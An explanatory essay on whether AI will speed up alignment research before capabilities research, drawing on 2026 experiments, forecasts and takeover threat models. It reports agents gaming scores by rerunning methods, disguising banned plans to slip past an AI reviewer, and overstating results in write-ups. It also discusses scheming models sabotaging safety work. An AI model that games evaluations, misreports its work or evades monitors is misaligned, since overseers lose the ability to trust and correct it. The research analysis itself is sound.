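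*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on ten familiar faults of language models rather than a research puzzle. The faults included deception, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, a team of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train that fault out of a small open-weight model. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor (GPU), and the agents used its score to decide what to try next. They continued for up to 48 hours.

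The scoring made it hard to succeed with a narrow trick. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, as a share of the whole gap. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, or that copied answers from a stronger model.

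The best methods closed 96% of the distance for reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 26% for sycophancy. The other seven results were between 39% and 79%. All ten improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether an agent's typical idea is better than an expert's. Agents can, however, search through many ideas cheaply. Running five of them for 48 hours cost about $960 plus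 the GPU, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without. In the April experiment, by contrast, agents that each started with a different broad direction improved much faster than agents without one, which mostly tried the same few approaches. The newer model may need less help, but the later problems were also better understood. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods followed a single published approach. Human direction probably matters more where nobody has published a good approach yet.

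Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was aiming to do well on that audit. Still, Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, while published training recipes use hundreds of thousands or more.

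A monitor detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also expect alignment research to slow down as the faults become harder to observe. Some may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. In 48 hours, a team of agents could try about 150 methods because each needed only half an hour of training. If each test took two days, five agents could complete only five tests in that time.

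### The same kind of test for capabilities research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar challenge in capabilities research. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better training technique. The standard to match was a technique from a paper that neither model had seen. The technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

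Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better top result by chance, which Fable 5 described in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper during training, did better but still did not match it, so implementing an idea was evidently an obstacle, as well as coming up with one.

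AI did much better in the study of alignment research than in the study of capabilities research, but the alignment study set a much lower standard. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat ideas that people had written in a day without testing them, while Owen and Bye's models had to match a method that had already worked well enough to publish.

A fairer comparison would put both kinds of research in one test, as the GDPx benchmark does. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) lists alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) among the benchmark's 11 domains. Scores from several generations of models could show in which of these two domains AI is improving faster.

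AI also shows poor judgement in research that has no single score to raise. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of Epoch AI's trial of AI on real work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In alignment research, the same mistake could make a dangerous model look harmless because it ran out of tokens before finishing a harmful task.

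This weakness may not last. The best models averaged 65% in October, and a month later Claude Fable 5.2 reached the 82% that Hong reported. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explains why AI might take over some parts of research long before others. He sorts research by how people can tell whether the results are good. The examples in the table are illustrative.

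| Kind of research | How people judge it | In capabilities research | In alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Check the score | Cut the cost of training a model | Reduce false statements on a benchmark |
| Ordinary experiments | Test and repeat them | Find out why agents fail at long tasks | Find out whether a model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching |
| Conceptual work | Think and argue about it | Propose a new way for machines to learn | Decide what would show that a much smarter AI is safe |

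Both of Anthropic's experiments measured progress on an alignment problem numerically. Carlsmith expects AI to do well at ordinary experiments too, because people have a fairly good record of judging them. Conceptual work is harder to automate, since experts disagree even about which existing alignment research is good. Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first and using them to find better ways to judge conceptual work. For example, AIs could plant errors in thousands of arguments and measure which checking methods expose them.

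Capabilities research has its own evaluation problems, and Carlsmith takes some comfort from this. If companies cannot trust AI's work on many valuable tasks, they have a commercial reason to solve the problem, and alignment researchers can use the solution. But companies might automate capabilities research well before the rest of science. The solution could then come too late for alignment, where mistakes may also do more harm.

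In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, instead distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. Pipeline automation means having AI carry out a procedure that people have already designed, such as attacking a model in thousands of ways to find its weaknesses. Research automation means handing over the research itself, including the choice of what to try. Hobbhahn thought AI was already good enough to automate many pipelines but was much more sceptical that it could automate research.

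A field can move from difficult conceptual work to repetitive work that is easy to automate. In interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, someone first has to decide what counts as a meaningful pattern of activity. AI can then label millions of patterns by looking at the text that triggers each one.

In research, Hobbhahn expects AI to progress from well-defined 30-minute projects to four-hour projects, then to projects of eight hours or more, and finally to projects lasting months. By the eight-hour stage, he expects it also to cope with vague instructions and have fairly useful ideas of its own. The agents in Anthropic's experiments worked for longer than eight hours and had useful ideas, but people had defined their problems very precisely, so the experiments didn't show whether the agents could handle vague instructions.

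In METR's November tests, models designed no useful evaluations. This casts doubt on Hobbhahn's hopeful prediction that AI specialised in building safety tests might arrive at least one model generation before AI that could automate AI research in general. The result matters because Wen and colleagues concluded from their own experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from ideas and experiments to designing good tests.

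### Ten research areas compared

Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the most detailed attempt to predict whether alignment or capabilities research will speed up first. It begins with two imagined worlds. In World 1, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't speed up alignment research until 2032. In World 2, the order is reversed. If each speed-up is tenfold, the field that speeds up first makes 20 years of progress at today's pace by 2032, while the other makes two years' worth. World 2 is much safer because researchers can solve the main safety problems before more capable models make them urgent.

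To judge which world is likelier, Wehner rated five safety areas and five capabilities areas on seven factors. The safety areas are:

- interpretability;
- alignment theory;
- scalable oversight, which helps people supervise AI that is better than they are at a task;
- AI control, which limits the harm an untrustworthy model can do;
- tests for dangerous capabilities.

The capabilities areas are pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, training data, efficiency, and the "scaffolding" software that lets a model act as an agent. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and a high rating means the factor makes an area easier for AI to speed up. The last two columns average Wehner's ratings over each group of five.

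| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 3.25 | 6.80 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 7.88 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
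| Economic incentive | 0.5 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.53** | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Each area's score is a weighted average. The weights add up to 8.6, so the score for interpretability is

(1.0 × 7.62 + 1.5 × 4.56 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 2.5 × 3.88 + 2.5 × 7.88 + 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.5 × 3.88) / 8.6 = 47.58 / 8.6 ≈ 5.53.

Scaffolding has the highest score, at 7.35, followed by efficiency at 7.09. Alignment theory has the lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and offers almost no clear feedback. But the scores for capabilities and safety research overlap. Pre-training algorithms score only 5.37, behind tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), AI control (5.78) and interpretability. Wehner concludes that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, an outcome closer to World 1.

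### How much depends on the weights?

The two factors with the most weight nearly cancel out. Clear feedback favours capabilities research by about four points, and limits on computing power favour safety research by about three and a half. The rest of capabilities research's lead comes mostly from insight, scheming and economic incentives.

The order therefore depends on how much a shortage of computing power holds research back. Safety research has the higher average if the weight on that factor rises from 2.5 to above about 5.4 (from 29% to above about 47% of the total weight) and the other weights stay the same. Someone who thinks that AI companies are much shorter of chips than of researchers could reasonably choose such a weight.

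Even then, scaffolding and efficiency would still have the two highest scores, at about 7.2 and 6.6, ahead of every area of safety research. The averages for safety research and other AI research would be equal because AI control, tests for dangerous capabilities and interpretability would overtake post-training methods and training data, while pre-training algorithms would fall to last place.

A shortage of computing power could sharply limit how much AI speeds up research. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for chips, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double their speed. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time. The weighted average doesn't reflect this limit, because excellent feedback can offset a severe shortage of chips in the calculation.

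A geometric mean penalises very low ratings more heavily. With the same ratings and weights, it lowers the score for pre-training algorithms from 5.37 to 4.63. It lowers the score for alignment theory even more, from 4.04 to 2.67, because alignment theory has low ratings for feedback and insight. The average scores become 4.6 for safety and 6.2 for capabilities, so the lead of capabilities research grows.

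The 2026 experiments support the idea that safety research needs less computing power than capabilities research, at least for now. About 150 half-hour training runs use 75 GPU-hours, while Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000. That advantage will shrink if researchers have to study faults that appear only in large models working for days. AI could also reduce the shortage of computing power in capabilities research by designing better experiments or making training more efficient.

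The ratings are more uncertain than their two decimal places suggest. Wehner spent about a week on the project and averaged personal judgements, weighted at five-eighths, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The chatbots learned from much of the same public writing about AI research, so their agreement would add little independent evidence. Wehner calls the conclusions highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights.

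The model also gives no dates. A lead of 1.24 points could mean a month or five years, and it would matter little if one new generation of AI sped up every area almost at once. Wehner's result is best read as an argument about which areas have an advantage, and the argument is strongest for those at the top and bottom of the list.

### Scheming, insight and shared methods

Scheming could damage safety research more than capabilities research. A model with hidden aims has a reason to sabotage research that might expose or change them, but much less reason to sabotage research that would make later models more powerful. Sabotage is also harder to notice in safety research. A worse training method produces a worse score, but a flawed argument about the safety of a future model may look as good as a sound one.

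This objection makes the outlook for safety research worse, but Wehner's forecast does not depend on it. Removing the scheming factor reduces the lead of capabilities research from 1.24 points to 0.94, while giving scheming the same weight as feedback would increase the lead to 2.4. A schemer might also have some use for alignment research, since, as Carlsmith points out, an AI that escaped human control would probably need to solve the alignment problem for itself to make sure that its successors shared its aims. But it would have good reason to keep the solution secret.

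Wehner may also underestimate how much insight capabilities research needs. One reader objected that all five capabilities areas concern improvements to today's language models and leave out advances like the transformer, the design behind those models, which opened up a new kind of AI. Wehner accepted that the forecast would matter much less if the most capable AI came from a different approach. Owen and Bye's results also support the objection, since their models struggled to invent a technique even with a clear number to improve.

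If capabilities research needs as much insight as safety research, its lead falls to 0.86 points, so this change alone does not reverse the order either. But if scheming is also left out, a weight of 3.7 on computing power is enough to put safety research ahead. Several modest disagreements with Wehner could together produce the opposite forecast.

It is also hard to speed up one field without helping the other. A method that stops AI agents from exaggerating their results would make them more useful to both kinds of researcher. A general solution to the weak-teacher problem would also help both, because companies could use it to train models on tasks that nobody can mark reliably. The software that ran Anthropic's alignment agents could search for better training methods of almost any kind if someone gave it a different score to optimise.

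Alignment and capabilities research share methods, so either is less likely to get far ahead of the other, at least in research whose results can be clearly scored. These methods help much less with conceptual work, where there is no score to give the software. If AI speeds up everything except conceptual work, alignment research may be held back more than capabilities research, because it relies on conceptual arguments to decide whether a new kind of model is safe.

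### Errors that nobody notices

Faster research is useful only if its conclusions are right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could leave a developer confident in wrong conclusions, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. The developer needs a realistic estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, and cannot get one by releasing the model to see what happens.

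Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, but alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as a model's answers to questions about honesty, and judge from them how it would behave in situations that nobody can safely test. People often make such judgements badly. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. An alignment researcher may discover a comparable mistake only after a dangerous model is in use.

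Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors of judgement to be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model being tested that it is a test.

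Combining evidence is another weak point. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if copies of one AI designed all three, the tests may share a false assumption. If that assumption makes them all fail together in 5% of cases, they will all miss the model at least 50 times as often. A developer who assumed the errors were independent would then be far too confident, even if the error rate given for each test was correct.

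Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks avoid part of this problem because they use a fixed test, rather than a fallible reviewer, to determine whether a method works. But someone still has to judge whether a better score means a safer model. AI can therefore greatly speed up the measurable part of alignment research without making the final safety decision any more certain.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Developers could train AI on tasks that people can mark and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks that people can't mark, or they could use AI to help people mark harder work. Wen and colleagues' agents were studying a small version of the first approach. If these or later agents find a method that works in general, AI could help to automate research that has no score. But the researchers could check a PGR of 0.97 only because they already had the correct labels.

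### Which threshold has AI reached?

Between April and August 2026, AI reached the first threshold, matching professionals in tests, for alignment problems with clear scores. It has not reached that threshold for alignment research as a whole, since it still designs poor evaluations and makes basic errors when it interprets experiments.

There is little evidence about the second threshold, beating the best people. Chen and colleagues say that their 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field, and that researchers at leading AI companies might have developed better ideas with more time and resources. A contest that gave such researchers several days to run experiments would be a much harder test.

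The third threshold requires AI models to behave better in use. Neither of Anthropic's experiments improved a model that the public uses, although the early version of Opus 4.8 did almost as well as the released one on the audit. A stronger test would apply the agents' training to a model before release, then compare its behaviour over weeks of real work with that of a model trained in the usual way.

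## Could automated AI research bring the remaining skills almost at once?

AI will probably speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research. Faster capabilities research should speed up progress in every skill, so gaps of several years between skills could shrink to months. Measurements from inside AI companies suggest this acceleration has started. But the measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and progress would have to become several times faster than it is now for AI to master the remaining skills almost at once.

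### How the gaps would close

Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, an overview for policymakers. If AI could do their jobs, companies could run enough copies of it to add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those copies would help build a better AI, and copies of that AI would do even better research. In an intelligence explosion, this loop would produce years of AI progress in months or less.

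Models that are better at one skill are usually better at others, so the loop should help with negotiation and strategy even if nobody works on them directly. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would master strategy three years after cyberdefence. If progress became ten times faster, the gap would be less than four months.

Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

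### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the effect of this automation. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

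The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

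METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. But outsiders can't check METR's guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

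The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, suggests another explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, only later. In that case AI's help with research explains less of the change, and there is less reason to expect the pace to keep rising.

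Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, Mythos Preview could have been a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that pattern, which helps to rule out this simpler objection. They are still compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, which predicts a lasting change of pace.

Even a real doubling may not extend to every skill. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found none in one, which uses a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If AI progress accelerates mainly where companies concentrate their training, faster research could widen the gap between AI's programming and negotiation skills.

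### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly explain the increase.

In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones, so the claim is partly a forecast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

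The exact date matters little, given how rough the measurements are. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this claim was less confident in a private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

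### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published evidence from pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains OpenAI's record of this loss, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

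AI may have had little to do with this. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If this explanation is right, much of the improvement was catching up and will not happen again. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

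Loss is also a poor guide to skill. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, adds that the Epoch index shows no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. The negotiating skill of OpenAI's models has evidently not improved seven times as fast.

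### How fast could progress become?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates what would happen once AI could do all of a company's AI research. Davidson and Houlden, who work with the research organisation Forethought, assume that AI can at first replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They hold computing power constant, so all further progress comes from better software, including algorithms, data and training methods.

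Their median guess is that software would then improve eight times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. They assume that software has been doubling in quality every three months, where one doubling is worth as much as running twice as many copies on the same chips. At eight times that pace, the first doubling takes 11 days. The time for each later one is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

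r is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. p is about 0.3 in their central case, and is lower when research depends more on computing power or when researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. At their median r of 1.2, the second doubling takes 3% less time than the first. At an r of 0.4, the bottom of their range, the second doubling takes 37% longer than the first, and after seven doublings software is improving more slowly than it did before AI took over the research. They also assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, so even an explosion eventually slows.

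The estimate of r is fragile. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision data and raised it to about 4 because better software also makes models more capable. They then cut it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer grow and improvements would get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so a slightly larger cut would have led them to predict a slowdown instead.

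Overall, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

Automating AI research would speed up progress even without an intelligence explosion. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson assumes that computing power keeps growing and that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to make progress keep accelerating. By his best guesses, full automation would then make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

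The table applies these estimates to two skills that would arrive three years apart at the old pace. The estimates base the old pace on slightly different periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Source of the estimate | Overall speed-up | Three-year gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | 26 months |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 19 months |
| Davidson, full automation without an explosion | 2.1 | 17 months |
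| Davidson and Houlden, median speed-up at the start | 4 | 9 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, faster scenarios (about 20% likely) | 10 or more | Less than 4 months |

Only the last row comes close to "almost at once". The table also assumes that every skill speeds up equally. Davidson and Houlden's model cannot be used to test this assumption because it tracks only the effective computing power behind an AI system and does not represent separate skills.

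### Waiting for chips and people

A shortage of computing power already offsets much of AI's help with research. If software and computing power contribute equally to progress, and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in software research, the pace of that research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour.

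Cotra reaches a range of four to nine by similar reasoning, then settles on about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 in their own work. On the same simple assumptions, quadrupling the pace of overall progress would require software progress to be seven times as fast and 49 times as much labour.

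Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more chips, but do not rule out the more moderate view that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did, but says he is still unsure whether one will happen.

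Slow experiments are another limit. If AI speeds up only the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Suppose a team has ten ideas a month and can test ten. If AI triples the number of ideas but not the number of tests, the team will have 240 untested ideas after a year. It will learn faster only if AI also helps it pick the ideas most worth testing.

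Software researchers can run many of their tests on a computer. For persuasion, negotiation and strategy, the most informative tests need people, who do not respond faster because the research does. The time until a skill arrives is then roughly

arrival time = work that AI can speed up / speed-up + time spent waiting for people.

The figures in this table are invented, and all times are in months.

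| Skill | Work AI can speed up | Waiting for people | Arrival at today's pace | Arrival with a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 12 | 12 | 24 | 13 |
| Alignment experiments | 36 | 1 | 37 | 5 |
| Strategy | 36 | 24 | 60 | 28 |

The tenfold speed-up in research shrinks the gap between negotiation and strategy from three years to just over one. No speed-up can reduce it below 12 months, because the waiting times for the two skills differ by that much. The tenfold speed-up also moves alignment experiments from more than a year after negotiation to more than eight months before it.

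Better AI could shorten some of the waiting by running more trials at once or simulating people more accurately. If a general model learned to negotiate from its other training, it might not need any trials with people. But researchers who want to know whether persuasion lasts ten months would still have to wait that long to find out.

### When safety research could fall furthest behind

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that uneven automation would be most dangerous in the middle of this process. He uses the term "safety tax" for how much developers have to invest in safety to stay safe as AI becomes more powerful. He expects the tax to be low for AI about as capable as people, which would find it hard to build up enough power to threaten humanity, and low again for strong superintelligence, because earlier systems would have worked out much of how to align it. In between, mildly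 or moderately superintelligent AI could do enormous harm before anyone had a reliable way to make it safe.

Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is also most likely to outrun safety research in this period, between mild and strong superintelligence. Until AI reaches mild superintelligence, its ability to automate research improves at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. Between the two levels, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and still unable to automate others. Strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and progress in each would depend largely on how much computing power developers gave that field.

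Safety research could in principle get ahead of capabilities research. But capabilities research has better measures of success, and safety research may need more philosophical judgement. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI with a deep enough understanding of a field could do without clear measures. Current models still seem to need them, since they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

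If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the safety tax could rise sharply. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety research for every three units of capabilities research, so it spends 25% of its research effort on safety. AI then makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive. To keep the same ratio, the company would have to spend 62.5% of its effort on safety. Few companies would do that willingly while their competitors were advancing at ten times the old pace.

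Even a short delay could therefore leave safety research far behind. If it reached a tenfold speed-up two months after capabilities research did, models would have made as much progress in those two months as they previously made in 20.

### Which gaps could vanish?

Much of the compression may already have happened at the first threshold, where AI matches professionals in tests. AI has reached that level in at least part of each of the five skills. The largest remaining gaps are in strategy as a whole and in the parts of alignment research that need judgement. General improvements in reasoning could close these gaps quickly, as they seem to have done in forecasting, where AI went from far behind professionals to matching them in about a year.

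AI could also plausibly reach the second threshold, beating the best people in tests, in all the remaining skills at almost the same time, but this would be hard to confirm. Researchers could organise a contest between AI and leading negotiators within months. Showing that AI was slightly better than the best strategists would take hundreds of real decisions, and by then several new generations of models might have replaced the one they were testing.

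Gaps between skills are much more likely to last at the third threshold, which is changing outcomes in the world. Suppose AI surpassed everyone at cyberdefence and negotiation in the same week. Phone makers could send out its security fixes within a month, but a power plant might have to wait 18 months for its next shutdown to install them. A treaty that AI helped to negotiate could wait years for parliaments to approve it. AI could shorten some of these delays, such as by testing a fix on a copy of the plant's control system, but the plant's managers would still have to agree to install it.

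## Which safety strategies depend on which order?

Several AI safety plans use one AI skill to protect people against another, so they work only if the protective skill comes first. Some may need a lead of only a few months, while others would need years. The general idea behind them is Carlsmith's "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity.

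### The sweet spot

In an essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which frontier models could radically improve safety if people can get them to do the work, but have no realistic way to disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. Improving safety includes alignment research, better forecasts of risk, and help with agreements to hold back dangerous development.

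Carlsmith pictures capability as a single line, along which AI becomes useful at one point and dangerous at another. He accepts that this is a simplification. Because skills arrive at different times, their order affects how long the sweet spot lasts:

length of sweet spot = date AI could take power − date AI becomes useful for safety

Suppose AI masters persuasion in year 1, hacking in year 2, alignment research in year 4 and strategy in year 6. If an AI would need persuasion, hacking and strategy together to take power, the sweet spot, when AI can do alignment research but can't yet take power, lasts from year 4 to year 6. If hacking alone were enough, there would be no sweet spot, because AI could take power two years before it mastered alignment research. Even if all three skills were needed, the sweet spot might end early if a person did the planning for a model that was bad at strategy.

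Each use of AI can have its own sweet spot. Carlsmith notes that AI may be able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. If AI masters negotiation in year 3, the sweet spot for using it to reach agreements lasts three years instead of two.

Precautions can lengthen the sweet spot. If power companies have fixed most of the flaws in their systems, an AI has to be a much better hacker before it is dangerous. Faster progress shortens the sweet spot, just as it shortens the gaps between skills.

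The sweet spot also affects when to slow down. Suppose companies are willing to slow down for a total of six months. If they do it before AI can help with safety, they gain six months of mostly human work. If they wait until AI makes safety research five times as productive, they gain the equivalent of 30 months. But Carlsmith also sees reasons to slow down early. It would give companies and governments practice, and people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

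Carlsmith's "spicy zone" lies beyond the sweet spot. In this zone, AI could disempower humanity, and people rely on it choosing not to. The danger is greater if AI has many easy routes to power, or if a few copies could succeed on their own. Carlsmith expects that anyone who keeps building towards superintelligence will eventually have to enter this zone, and will need enough progress in alignment to trust the models' motives.

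### Why the sweet spot might go to waste

A long sweet spot helps only if people can tell good safety work from bad, which is hardest in conceptual alignment research. Carlsmith worries less about judging work in forecasting, cybersecurity and the design of devices that monitor how chips are used, so AI could be very helpful in those areas while its alignment research remained hard to trust.

Another danger is that a scheming model might work well on making AI more powerful but sabotage work on making it safe. Carlsmith sees three possible ways to avoid this. The first models able to do the research may not scheme, or researchers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, people could limit what untrusted models can do and accept only work from them that can be checked thoroughly. He says this last option should scare us, and that anyone who tries it should aim to stop as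 soon as possible.

AI may also have too little time to help with safety. It might become good at capabilities research long before it becomes good at safety work, or it might become good at both together, only weeks before models become dangerous. Carlsmith offers no easier solution than slowing capabilities research and devoting enough money and computing power to safety to use the extra time.

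### Yudkowsky's objection

Carlsmith's remaining worry is that any AI able to help enough would already be able to take over. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known case for this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that if one company builds a weak and harmless AI, another can still build a dangerous one six months later. The first company therefore has to use its AI for something big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal" use.

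Yudkowsky's example is destroying all the world's graphics processors. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation. An AI that could do it could probably also kill everyone, so people would be safe only if it did not want to. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators keep it stable. He says nobody has found a use of AI that is weak enough to be harmless but strong enough to stop everyone else, and he sees no reason why one should exist.

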